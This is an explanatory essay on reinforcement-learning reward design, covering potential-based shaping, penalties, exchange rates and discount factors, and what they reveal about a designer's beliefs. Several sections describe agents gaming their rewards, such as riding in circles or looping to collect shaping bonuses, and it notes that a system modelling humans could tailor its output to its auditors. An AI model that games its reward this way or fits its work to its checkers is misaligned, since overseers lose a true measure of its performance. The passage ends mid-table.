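# What shaping rewards, penalties, termination rules and discount factors reveal about a designer's beliefs

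## The bare success signal and what designers add to it

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns a task by trial and error, from numbers that score its behaviour. Designers choose those numbers. They could reward the program only when it completes the task and let it learn the rest through practice. Many also add bonuses for progress, penalties for wasteful or dangerous actions, rules that stop an attempt early, a limit on how long an attempt can last, and a discount that makes late rewards count less than early ones. Some now have a language model write the scoring code. Each addition is based on somebody's belief about how the task works, and a person who sees the scores or the scoring code can try to infer that belief.

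### Agents, rewards and episodes

The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, such as the position and speed of every joint in a robot's arm. The agent takes an *action*, the state changes, and the agent gets a *reward*, which is a single number. The rule that picks an action in each state is the agent's *policy*, and training adjusts the policy so that it brings in more reward. Many tasks fall into separate attempts, each with a start and an end, and one such attempt is an *episode*. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the *return* from time t as the rewards from then on, added up, with each further step of delay multiplying a reward's worth by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

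G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

The *bare success signal*, which is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, is the simplest reward that still defines the task. A person still has to write the check that decides what counts as completion. An *engineered reward* adds terms based on *designer knowledge*, meaning what the designer believes about how to solve the task, how hard its parts are and which side effects matter. The *observer* is the person or system that draws inferences from the reward, and may be someone reading the data or the code, or the trained system itself.

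### The textbook advice, and why designers depart from it

Textbooks favour something close to the bare signal. Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, tell designers to score what they want to happen in the environment, not how they think the agent should behave. If a designer rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift, its best plan is to clean the floor, dump the dirt and clean the floor again. If she instead gives it a point for each clean square at each time step, dumping the dirt gains it nothing. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set this passage beside a very similar one from Sutton and Barto's standard text on reinforcement learning, and summarise the shared rule as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Sutton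 and Barto add that knowledge of good behaviour belongs in the agent's starting policy or in its starting value function, which is its first estimate of the return to expect from each state.

A designer can follow that rule and still add terms to the bare success signal. Russell and Norvig suggest that the vacuum cleaner's score might include a penalty for electricity and noise. The rule allows this penalty because both are outcomes, but the designer still chose to add it, and an observer who finds it learns that the designer minds noise. The rule does keep out the designer's beliefs about which route to take and which intermediate steps matter.

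In practice, designers add those beliefs anyway. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 included *shaping terms*, auxiliary rewards meant to guide learning rather than to define success. They found two more arguable, and admit that the sorting is partly subjective where a paper does not discuss shaping. The terms rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles, keeping their distance from them, or steering straight at all times. One reward function penalised lane changes, which is reasonable on an empty road but bad when a pedestrian ahead is behaving unpredictably and the next lane is free. A reader could tell from these reward functions what each team took good driving to be.

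The designers added to the success signal because most of the value of a drive lies in whether the car arrives, and after minutes or hours of steering it is hard to tell which decisions contributed to that result. Murphy describes the general problem as *sparse reward*, where the reward is zero for almost every state and action, so the agent gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it happens to reach the goal.

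A small example shows how quickly the time needed to find a reward by chance can grow. An agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. It can step forward or back, but a wall behind cell 0 stops it from leaving the corridor. Reaching cell 4 completes the task and gives a reward of 1. (Murphy uses a similar example, a line of five states with a reward of 1 for entering the last.) An untrained agent that picks its direction by coin toss needs 20 steps on average to reach the goal, and every reward before that is 0. In a corridor of 101 cells, the average is 10,100 steps. If a step back instead sends the agent all the way to the start, the five-cell corridor takes 30 steps on average and the 101-cell one takes about 2.5 × 10³⁰, which is too many to simulate.

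A designer who knows that forward is the right direction can remove the difficulty by giving a small reward for each forward step. Murphy describes shaping as adding "prior knowledge about what we believe good states should look like". Russell and Norvig point out that an agent with no experience would have to act at random unless its designer gave it some help, much as evolution gives animals reflexes that keep them alive while they learn.

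Their chapter also has a good example of how such help reveals the assumptions behind it. A dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball on the way, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. This behavior shows that evolution built in the assumption that the ball would still be there.

Knox and colleagues warn that a shaping term can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. The designer may notice only the faster learning. In the corridor, if forward steps are rewarded and backward steps are not penalized, an agent can collect more reward by repeatedly stepping back and forth over the same spot than by finishing. The designer can prevent this by subtracting for each backward step the same amount that the forward step added. This is the simplest case of deriving every bonus from a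 *potential*, a number for how promising each state looks.

### Where the question comes from

Interest in what a reward reveals comes partly from outside reward design. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant argue for more work on advanced AI systems without human models, meaning learned models of what people prefer, approve of or do. One of their reasons is that human models make audits less independent. Suppose an AI system designs a city's mass transit network and the result looks good to the people who check it. If the system has learned what people approve of, their approval is weaker evidence that the network is good, because the system may have fitted its design to them. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as higher *mutual information* between the system's output and its auditors' judgement, where mutual information measures how much knowing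 one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Another reason they prefer a system to know little about human preferences is that they expect a bug to do more harm if the faulty behaviour depends on that knowledge.

Kumar and Garrabrant think a system trained in a procedurally generated world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. A program that learns from a numerical reward in a simulated world therefore seems like a good candidate for an AI without human models. But they add that even tasks that seem unrelated to people reveal at least a little about the human motives behind them, and that puzzles contain information about their designers. They don't estimate how much information such tasks reveal.

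Rewards are an obvious place to look for a leak, since a person writes them to influence the learner. DeepMind (2021) framed reward design as a kind of message. Alice picks a task and turns her choice into a source of reward, and Bob, the learner, has only that signal to learn from. The researchers asked whether some reward function can always convey Alice's task to Bob. The leak that Kumar and Garrabrant describe raises the opposite worry, that Bob, or someone else who sees the rewards, learns more about Alice than which task she picked. Work on inverse reward design starts from a related idea and treats the reward a designer wrote as a clue to the one she meant.

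### Excess information

Mutual information makes it possible to put a number on the extra. Let K be a belief of the designer's that the observer does not know, and let O be what the observer sees. The observer's uncertainty about K before looking is the entropy H(K), in bits, and the average uncertainty left afterwards is H(K | O). The mutual information is the difference:

I(K; O) = H(K) − H(K | O)

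The *excess information* in an engineered set-up is then what it shows about K beyond what the bare success signal would have shown:

excess information = I(K; engineered observations) − I(K; bare observations)

In the corridor, let K be the forward step that the designer thinks is hardest. The observer considers each of the four forward steps equally likely to be K, so H(K) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The designer gives a reward of 1 for success, plus a bonus of 3 for step K and 1 for each other forward step. The observer knows this scheme and watches the agent walk straight to the goal.

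Under the bare signal, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1 whichever step the designer worries about, so the observer learns 0 of the 2 bits. Under the engineered reward, if the first step pays 1, it is an ordinary step, which leaves three candidates and gives the observer log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. If it pays 3, it is the step the designer worries about, and the observer gains the full 2 bits. These outcomes have probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, so the average gain from watching one step is 0.811 bits. That average is the mutual information, and since the bare signal gives nothing, it is also the excess over the bare signal.

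| Forward steps seen | Bits gained if every step so far was ordinary | Bits gained on average | Bits from the bare signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.415 | 0.811 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Three steps are always enough. If none of them paid 3, the fourth will.

An observer can also learn where the goal is from the bare signal. Suppose the observer starts out thinking cells 1 to 4 are equally likely to hold the goal. Each 0 on entering a new cell rules that cell out, and by the end of the walk the observer has the full 2 bits about the goal's location. The engineered reward also shows the goal over a whole walk, because the success reward makes the last step worth 2 or 4, while the other steps are worth 1 or 3. Its excess information about the goal's location is therefore zero. An observer can thus learn a good deal from a bare signal about what the designer wants, but nothing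 about which part she expects to go badly.

The 2-bit figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that K is the designer's opinion about which step is hardest. She may be wrong, and the rewards would reveal a mistaken opinion as clearly as a correct one. The second is that the observer knows what a bonus of 3 means. Knox and colleagues found that designers of driving rewards very commonly work by trial and error, adjusting the reward until the trained agent does better, and a number chosen this way may reflect no belief about difficulty. Suppose the designer is equally likely to have put the 3 on the step she thinks hardest or on a step picked at random. An observer who sees the 3 should then give that step a probability of 5/8 of being the one she thinks hardest, and each of the others 1/8. The information gained falls by more than three quarters, from 2 bits to about 0.45, because the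 observer is less sure how the designer chose the rewards, even though the rewards themselves are the same.

### Where each choice shows

Bonuses are the easiest design choices to spot because they appear in the rewards themselves. Other choices show only in how an episode ends, and some don't appear in the data. The table sorts these choices, with an example of each from the corridor. A *termination rule* is a condition on the state that ends an episode. A *time limit* ends an episode after a fixed number of steps, whatever the state. An *exchange rate* is how much of one reward term makes up for a given amount of another. *Reward code* is the program that computes the reward.

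| Choice | Where it shows | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward | Rewards received | 1 on entering cell 4 |
| Shaping term | Rewards received | 3 on one forward step, 1 on the others |
| Penalty | Rewards received | −0.1 on every step |
| Exchange rate | Rewards received, after both terms have appeared | A bonus of 3 makes up for 30 steps at −0.1 |
| Termination rule | The episode's end | The episode stops if the agent bumps into the wall behind cell 0 |
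| Time limit | The episode's end | The episode stops after 20 steps, in whatever cell |
| Discount factor | Only the learning update | With γ = 0.9 the bare rewards are still 0, 0, 0, 1, but the first step gets credit for 0.729 |
| Names, comments and unused branches in the reward code | Only the source text | A comment that calls the third step slippery |

At each step the agent receives only the sum of all the reward terms, so an observer of the rewards has to compare steps to separate them. The code lists the terms separately, but the published paper may give neither the terms nor their sum. Knox and colleagues tried to determine the exact reward function and the rest of the task for ten of their 19 driving publications, and they typically had to correspond with the authors to do it. They also advise that if a paper leaves out the termination conditions, the discount factor or the length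 of a time step, readers should treat the omission as a warning that nobody thought hard enough about the problem. An observer should be similarly careful with these settings, since a value chosen without thought is poor evidence of what the designer believed.

The trained system is in a stranger position than any human reader, because many policies never receive the reward as an input. In Murphy's general scheme the policy takes the agent's internal state z and returns an action. The reward r enters somewhere else, in the learning algorithm 𝒜 that changes the policy's parameters θ:

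θ_t = 𝒜(θ_{t−1}, a_t, z_t, r_t)

Here a is the action. The reward changes a policy of this kind during training, but the policy never takes the reward as input and can run without it afterward. Any information the policy holds about the designer must have come from the updates. It cannot hold more about K than the training data did, unless the designer also put her belief into the starting policy, as Sutton and Barto recommend.

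A trained policy's behaviour may well contain less information about K than the rewards do. Suppose the designer thinks the third step is the hardest and sets the rewards along the corridor to 1, 1, 3 and 2, where the 2 includes the reward for success. Each backward step subtracts the reward that the matching forward step added, and γ = 1. A fully trained policy steps forward in every cell and would do so whichever step had the 3, so its behaviour contains 0 bits about K.

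Many training methods also keep a *critic*, a second learned function that estimates the return from each state. For this corridor, an accurate critic gives cells 0 to 3 the values 7, 6, 5 and 2. The drop from 5 to 2 matches the bonus of 3 on the third step, so anyone who inspects the critic can recover both bits. A policy stopped halfway through training could reveal an intermediate amount of information, since larger returns tend to produce larger updates.

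Some agents do take in rewards as they act. Murphy describes one kind that keeps a running estimate of how its environment gives rewards, updates that estimate by Bayes' rule after every reward, and uses it to choose the next action. For such an agent, the reward of 3 on the third step is evidence like any other, and the agent could in principle do the same calculation as the human observer.

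## Shaping terms and the progress estimate inside them

To pay an agent for progress, a designer has to decide what progress is. One way is to give every state s a potential, written Φ(s). Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to turn potentials into bonuses without changing which policy is best. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward on top of the task's own:

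F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1 this is just the rise in potential, so a move back costs what the move forward earned.

### Why the best policy stays the same

The proof takes a few lines of addition. Suppose an episode passes through the states s_0, s_1, …, s_T. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s_1) and the second contributes −γΦ(s_1). The same happens at every later state, so all the middle terms cancel and the sum shrinks, or telescopes, to

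γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If the designer gives every terminal state a potential of 0, the discounted shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s_0) whichever route the agent takes. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's expected return by the same constant and doesn't change how the policies rank.

In the same five-cell corridor, a designer could set Φ to −6, −5, −4, −1 and 0 for cells 0 to 4. With γ = 1, an agent that walks straight from cell 0 to the goal earns 1 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 6 in shaping rewards. An agent that steps back once from cell 1 to cell 0 on the way also earns 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 6.

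Setting Φ to zero at terminal states matters most when an episode can end in more than one way. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) lists this as the only requirement on Φ in tasks with finite episodes. Without it, the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) depends on where the agent finished, and the agent could gain by finishing in the wrong place. A time limit leaves a similar but usually small remainder. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) puts it at about 4% of the largest potential for a limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99.

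Ng and his co-authors also proved that a shaping term of any other form can make a worse policy optimal in some environments, so a designer needs to know something about the environment at hand to use one safely. If the rewards include such a term, we can infer that the designer either had that knowledge or did not check.

### The potential as a starting guess

Many learners keep a table of *Q-values*, which estimate the return from taking each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that for such a learner, potential-based shaping has the same effect as filling in the table with Φ before training.

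One step in the corridor shows why, with γ = 1 and a reward of −0.1 per step before shaping. Learner A receives shaping rewards and starts with a table of zeros. Learner B receives no shaping rewards, but its table starts at Φ, so both actions in cell 0 begin at −6 and both actions in cell 1 begin at −5. Both learners step from cell 0 to cell 1. Q-learning moves the old estimate by a fraction of its error, which is the reward plus the best value in the next state minus the old estimate. For A the error is 0.9 + 0 − 0 = 0.9. For B it is −0.1 + (−5) − (−6) = 0.9. Wiewiora shows by induction that the errors stay equal as long as the two learners have the same experiences.

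A and B also choose actions in the same way. B's entries exceed A's by Φ(s), but the excess is the same for every action in a state, and most learners choose using only the differences between the actions' values. These include learners that always pick the action with the highest value and those that use either of the two most popular methods for mixing in random exploration.

The potential is therefore the designer's guess at the value of each state before the agent has any experience. Sutton and Barto advised putting such knowledge in the starting value function rather than in the reward. The two are equivalent for a tabular learner, but only A's rewards contain Φ. With training, B's table converges to the true values of cells 0 to 3, which are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so its starting guess disappears. A's table converges to the true values minus Φ, which gives 6.6, 5.7, 4.8 and 1.9. Anyone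 who can work out the true values can therefore recover Φ by subtraction.

The equivalence is only approximate in much current practice. Khabibullaev and Dandekar derive a version for learners with a separate critic. It requires an unnormalised reward, but their software, like much other software, rescales rewards during training.

A guess can in principle be perfect, with Φ equal to the true value of each state under the best policy. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) examines this case. The best action then has an expected reward of exactly 0 in every state, and every other action has a negative one. In the corridor, a potential of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0 gives a reward of 0 for each forward step, −0.2 for each backward step and −0.1 for a bump into the wall. The sign of a single reward shows whether the last move was right, so the agent no longer has to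 work out which of its earlier moves led to success, and an observer can read the solution from the rewards just as easily.

*Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2015) calls the search for the true potential meaningless, because a designer who had it would have solved the task and would not need to train anything. Real potentials are rough guesses, and the approximations in them reveal what the designer believed. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on the 1999 paper, describes two potentials tested in that paper. One is for a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes the intended way with probability 0.8. It sets Φ to minus the number of cells left to the goal, divided by 0.8, so each cell of progress raises the potential by 1.25. An observer who recovers that number can work out that the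 designers expected 0.8 cells of progress per step.

In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential rose by the same amount for each flag collected. An observer would see from this that the designers split the task into five stages and at first treated them as equally long. They also tried a more finely tuned estimate.

### Reading the potential off the rewards

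An observer who sees only the rewards can recover most of Φ if the agent sometimes backtracks. The table gives the total reward for each move in the corridor, using the original Φ values of −6, −5, −4, −1 and 0, a penalty of 0.1 per step, and a reward of 1 for success.

| Cells | Forward, γ = 1 | Back, γ = 1 | Forward, γ = 0.9 | Back, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 1.4 | −0.5 |
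| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.9 | −3.1 | 3.0 | −2.7 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.9 | none | 1.9 | none |

When γ = 1, the reward for moving from cell 0 to cell 1 is the potential gap minus the step penalty, which is 0.9, and the reward for moving back is minus the gap minus the penalty, which is −1.1. Half the difference between the two rewards is therefore the gap, (0.9 + 1.1)/2 = 1, and minus half their sum is the penalty, −(0.9 − 1.1)/2 = 0.1. The same calculation for cells 2 and 3 gives a gap of 3 and the same penalty of 0.1. The observer now knows which step the designer thought hardest and how much she penalized time.

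With γ = 0.9 the numbers look less tidy, but they contain one more fact. Call the two cells of a pair a and b, with b nearer the goal, and write c for the step cost. Then

forward + back = −(1 − γ)(Φ(a) + Φ(b)) − 2c

forward − back = (1 + γ)(Φ(b) − Φ(a))

The sums for the first two pairs are 0.9 and 0.7, a change of −0.2. The differences are 1.9 and 1.9, a total of 3.8. Both figures depend on the same rise in potential, from cell 0 to cell 2, and the step cost drops out when the observer subtracts one sum from the other. What remains is a ratio of size

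0.2/3.8 = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) = 1/19

and this gives γ = 0.9. This form of shaping copies the discount factor into the rewards, where it would not otherwise appear. Dividing each difference by 1 + γ = 1.9 then gives gaps of 1, 1 and 3.

The third pair works as a check. The sum falls by another 0.4, from 0.7 to 0.3, and the differences for the second and third pairs add up to 7.6, so the ratio is again 0.4/7.6, or 1/19. The observer has assumed that the shaping has the potential form, that every step carries the same penalty and that Φ stays fixed. If the ratios had disagreed, she would have known that at least one of these assumptions was wrong. The last can fail in current systems. In the vision-language-model work, for example, the potential can keep changing throughout training, so a forward reward from one week need not match a backward reward from the next.

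This method doesn't work for the final step, because entering cell 4 ends the episode and leaves no backward step to compare it with. With γ = 1, the observer knows only that the success reward and the last potential gap add up to 2. The success reward could be 1 with a gap of 1, or 2 with no gap. To tell which, she needs outside knowledge, such as the convention that the success reward is 1.

Discounting makes the ambiguity worse. Suppose another designer sets no time penalty, raises every non-terminal potential by one point and gives a reward of 1.9 for success. With γ = 0.9, her total reward on every move matches the table. An observer can still recover γ and the differences in potential among cells 0 to 3, but can't tell whether the designer minds delay without knowing the success reward before shaping.

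Single rewards or undiscounted totals can mislead an observer about what the designer wanted. With γ = 0.9, an agent that bumps into the wall behind cell 0 receives 0.5 each time, because staying in a state of negative potential adds (γ − 1)Φ(s), here 0.6, and the step penalty is 0.1. Twenty bumps add up to 10, while the straight walk to the goal adds up to 7.6, which would suggest that the designer wanted the agent at the wall. Discounting at 0.9 reverses the ranking, with the walk totaling 6.4 and endless bumping 5.

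Khabibullaev and Dandekar found the same pattern in trained agents. In runs where the agent never learned its task, it collected 2.51 to 2.77 in total reward in episodes that ran out of time, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 in episodes where it reached the goal.

The size of a gap needs as much care to interpret as its sign. If the potential is read literally as an estimate of value, with a penalty of 0.1 per time step, a gap of 3 means that the designer expects the third step to take 30 attempts. But designers often choose the scale for other reasons. Harutyunyan and colleagues tuned theirs because a factor that is too small has no effect and one that is too large overwhelms the task's own reward. In one of their tests, scaling the same potential by factors between 20 and 100 produced very different learning curves. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio between gaps, so it is safer to infer only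 that the designer thought the third step was three times as hard as the others.

### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

The observer's method depends on the backward penalty, which designers sometimes leave out. In the best-known case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

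Klassen reduces the problem to a line of states much like the corridor. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each forward move, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the round trip gives 1. With no discounting, an agent that repeats this round trip forever collects more reward than one that goes to the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each backward move, the round trip gives −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

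Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if a designer gives a bonus of max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), which rewards rises in potential without penalising falls, one trip round any loop earns half the total absolute change in potential along it. Their agents needed six actions, including turns, to move to a neighbouring square and back. At γ = 0.99, repeating this loop for ever was worth about 2.0, the same order of magnitude as the return from reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents they trained with this bonus learned the task, and nearly every episode under the final policies contained a loop.

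Removing the backward penalties lets an observer who never sees a reward work out where the designer put her largest bonus by watching the agent move. With the penalties in place, a fully trained agent's behaviour held 0 bits of information about the hardest step. Without them, a round trip between cells 2 and 3 earns 2.9 − 0.1 = 2.8, while one between cells 0 and 1 earns 0.8, so the agent that maximises reward moves back and forth over the third step.

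An omission of this kind also suggests that the designer pictured an agent that heads for the goal, perhaps slowly or clumsily, and did not consider one that turns round on purpose. The dung beetle has a similar built-in assumption, that the ball will still be there. The inference about the designer is fairly weak, because she might have known about the risk and expected a short time limit to contain it, or the reward might be a first draft. Randløv and Alstrøm described their loop as an early failure on the way to a working system.

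Fixes to shaping rewards also reveal designers' beliefs. In *ELLA*, Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021) trained agents to follow instructions such as "put the red ball next to the green key" and gave a bonus for simpler tasks that help, such as going to the red ball. They cite the bicycle example as the reason for two precautions. The agent can earn each bonus only once per episode, and if it completes the main task, the program subtracts all the bonuses from its final reward, adjusted for discounting. An observer who saw small rewards partway through and a final reward reduced by a matching amount could learn how the task divides into simpler ones and that the designers had considered that an agent might loop to collect bonuses.

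The designers only partly determined how this system breaks down tasks. They supplied the list of simple instructions, and a classifier learned during training which ones mattered for each task. The classifier initially treated every instruction as relevant, so the bonuses at first reflect the designers' list, then increasingly reflect the agent's successes.

### How much shaping speeds up learning

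Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that it helps the agent find that policy sooner. Wiewiora warned that a poor potential could slow learning, since a learner whose starting values are too low may need time exponential in the size of the task to find the goal.

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves one of the few results on how much a good initial estimate of state values can reduce *regret*, the learner's total shortfall from the best policy over T episodes. The learner starts with a rough estimate of each state's value instead of receiving a shaping reward, and the theory assumes that the true value is never more than β times that estimate. The learner uses the estimate to shrink the bonuses that make it try unfamiliar actions and to cap its own value estimates. Once the cap for a route falls below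 the value of the best route, the learner abandons the capped route and every state it could reach only that way.

Leaving out logarithmic factors, the leading part of their bound on regret grows with

√(states not ruled out × actions × T)

In the bound for ordinary exploration, the full number of states appears under the square root. In one test maze, a double corridor, the agent starts in the middle and the goal lies to the left, so a good estimate lets the agent ignore the right half. Halving the states cuts this part of the bound by about 29%, or equivalently allows the same average shortfall after half as many episodes.

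In the simulations too, the learner that used value estimates generally accumulated less regret than the one without them. The researchers built these estimates by multiplying the true values by random factors, with β set to 1.5 or 1.9. The gain was large in the double corridor and much smaller in a single corridor, where exploration leads towards the goal anyway. Moderate errors in the estimates made little difference, but very large ones hurt performance. Because the estimates were based on the true values, the simulations show how much a nearly correct guess helps, and a designer's actual guess might be much less accurate.

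Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the kinds of guesses designers actually write. Their agents crossed a 9 × 9 grid to the far corner, through the single gap in a line of wall or lava. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. The agents saw only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 patch of the grid, but the program computed both potentials from the whole map. The researchers chose their main comparisons in advance and ran ten agents per condition. They scored each agent by the area under its success curve, where 1 would mean success from the start of training.

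| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The shortest-path potential helped a lot on the lava task, where unshaped agents mostly failed because they could not find the gap. The advantage over no shaping was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). On the wall task, unshaped agents already did well. With the small view, agents did worse with the straight-line potential than with no shaping, and three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. The researchers suspected that the reward for standing still was causing the loops, so they shifted the potential until standing still was penalized.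 Two of ten agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

Shaping also led more agents into lava early in training. In the first 500,000 training steps with the larger view, 22.5% of unshaped episodes on the lava task ended in lava, compared with 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line one. This happened because lava ends the episode and the potential is zero at terminal states, so stepping into lava raises the agent's potential from a negative value to 0. Halfway to the goal, under the straight-line potential, that step gives a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward gives about 0.12. The agent loses this advantage later, but an untrained agent has not learned that yet.

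Other recent results are just as mixed. In *RECREG* (2026), a study of learning under safety rules, an automatically built potential slightly destabilised one learner and left it with a suboptimal policy, while a different shaping scheme made the same learner more stable. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in speed on a humanoid robot, but the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale than ordinary bonuses. A 2026 drone study cited by Khabibullaev and Dandekar reported 43.75% success at top speed with a shortest-path distance and 0% with a straight-line distance, but its reward did not have the exact potential form.

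Modern training methods give further reasons for caution. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews shaping that changes during training. It examines which guarantees still hold with stored experience, learned critics and rescaled rewards, and lists as unresolved how the pace of change in the shaping relates to the learner's stability.

### Speed as a measure of information

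In Gupta's double corridor, the speed-up is a fairly good measure of how much the designer told the agent. Telling the agent that the goal lies to the left gives it one bit of information, which halves the number of states it has to search.

The measure breaks down in the corridor of five cells. One potential might rise by 1 at every step, and another by 1, 1, 3 and 1. Both reward every forward step more than the backward one, so a learner that follows the larger immediate reward reaches the goal in four steps with either, while a random walker needs 20 on average. The speed-up is the same, but only the unequal rises contain the two bits that identify which of the four steps the designer thinks is hardest.

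A potential can also reveal a lot without helping the agent. On the lava task, an observer could recover the straight-line potential as completely as the shortest-path one and would learn that its formula ignores lava, but the agents gained nothing from it. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe a similar case with an underpowered car that has to reverse up one slope before it can climb the other. One of their potentials rewarded the car for being further to the right, where the goal was. They called it "flawed by design" because the car must first move away from the goal. It helped at first, but then progress levelled off with the car still taking too many steps. An observer who recovered this potential would know what the designers had written, but would be wrong to think they believed its estimate of progress.

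Shaping can also speed up learning without any designer knowledge. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite 2025 work by Adamczyk and colleagues, who used the agent's own value estimates as the potential, so it reflected the agent's experience rather than a person's opinion about the task. This sped up learning in some environments and hurt it in others.

How much an observer learns about a designer from a shaping term depends on what the observer expected, and a less useful term can be more informative. Suppose she expects nine designers in ten to take the lava into account. She then learns about 0.15 bits from a shortest-path potential and 3.3 bits from a straight-line one, although only the shortest-path potential helps the agent. Her expectation may be wrong, however. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that straight-line distance is the usual choice in navigation because it is easy to calculate and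 needs no map of the walls, so a designer who uses it may still know that the lava is there.

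## Penalties and the weights between reward terms

A shaping term contains a guess about where progress lies. A penalty sets how strongly to discourage something, and an observer can interpret its size only by comparing it with the other rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the best policy unchanged, so a crash penalty of 5 means little until the observer knows what else adds or subtracts 5. The weights on the terms determine how much of one outcome is worth giving up for another.

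Suppose the agent in the corridor receives −0.1 for each step and 1 for reaching the goal, and may stop at any time without penalty. With no discounting, a walk that reaches the goal in n steps returns 1 − 0.1n. The direct four-step walk returns 0.6 and a ten-step walk returns 0, so stopping at once is better than taking more than ten steps. In the corridor of 101 cells, even the direct walk returns −9, so the best policy is to stop at once. Together, the step penalty and the goal reward make success worth ten steps. A reward for success alone does not specify how many steps success is worth, because without discounting the return is the same for a solution of four steps as for one of four thousand.

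As with the shaping bonuses, the agent's behaviour reveals less about the designer's beliefs than the rewards do. In the five-cell corridor, a fully trained agent walks straight to the goal at any step penalty below 0.25, so someone who only watches it can't tell whether the penalty is 0.1 or 0.2. The ten-step threshold also depends on the agent being able to stop without further penalty. If the penalty continues until a time limit, any solution within the limit scores higher than waiting.

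Small repeated penalties can add up to more than a single penalty that looks large. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a self-driving car stuck behind a stationary obstacle. If the car is penalized for every step without progress, crashing can give it a higher total reward than a long wait. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and 5 for a crash, this happens once the wait exceeds 50 steps.

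### How much risk a reward accepts

Knox and colleagues use a method from utility theory to work out exchange rates when outcomes are uncertain. Let A be a crash, B staying parked and C a completed trip, and let G be the return from each. An agent that maximises its expected return is indifferent between parking and driving when its chance p of completing the trip satisfies

G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

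Suppose parking returns 0, a completed trip 1 and a crash −5. Driving and parking have the same expected return when p − 5(1 − p) = 0, where p is the probability of completing a trip. This gives p = 5/6, or five completed trips for every crash. If the route is 10 km long and the crash comes halfway, the car covers 50 km on completed trips and 5 km on the trip that ends in a crash, or 55 km per crash. Driving has a higher expected return than parking only if the car averages more than 55 km per crash.

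A designer can also start from the level of safety she wants and work out the penalty. To require 2,000 km per crash on the same route, she has to set the crash penalty at 199.5 times the reward for a completed trip. If the only reward is for success, parking and crashing both return 0, so any chance of success makes driving worthwhile.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues could estimate these returns for nine of the ten driving publications they examined closely. In the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible. They left out discounting, assumed that the crash comes halfway through an otherwise good trip, and used their own estimates for missing details such as the length of the route. The table gives five of the nine.

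| Task | Collision penalty | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout (2019) | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway (2019) | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| City streets, by camera (2018) | 100 for a vehicle or pedestrian | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
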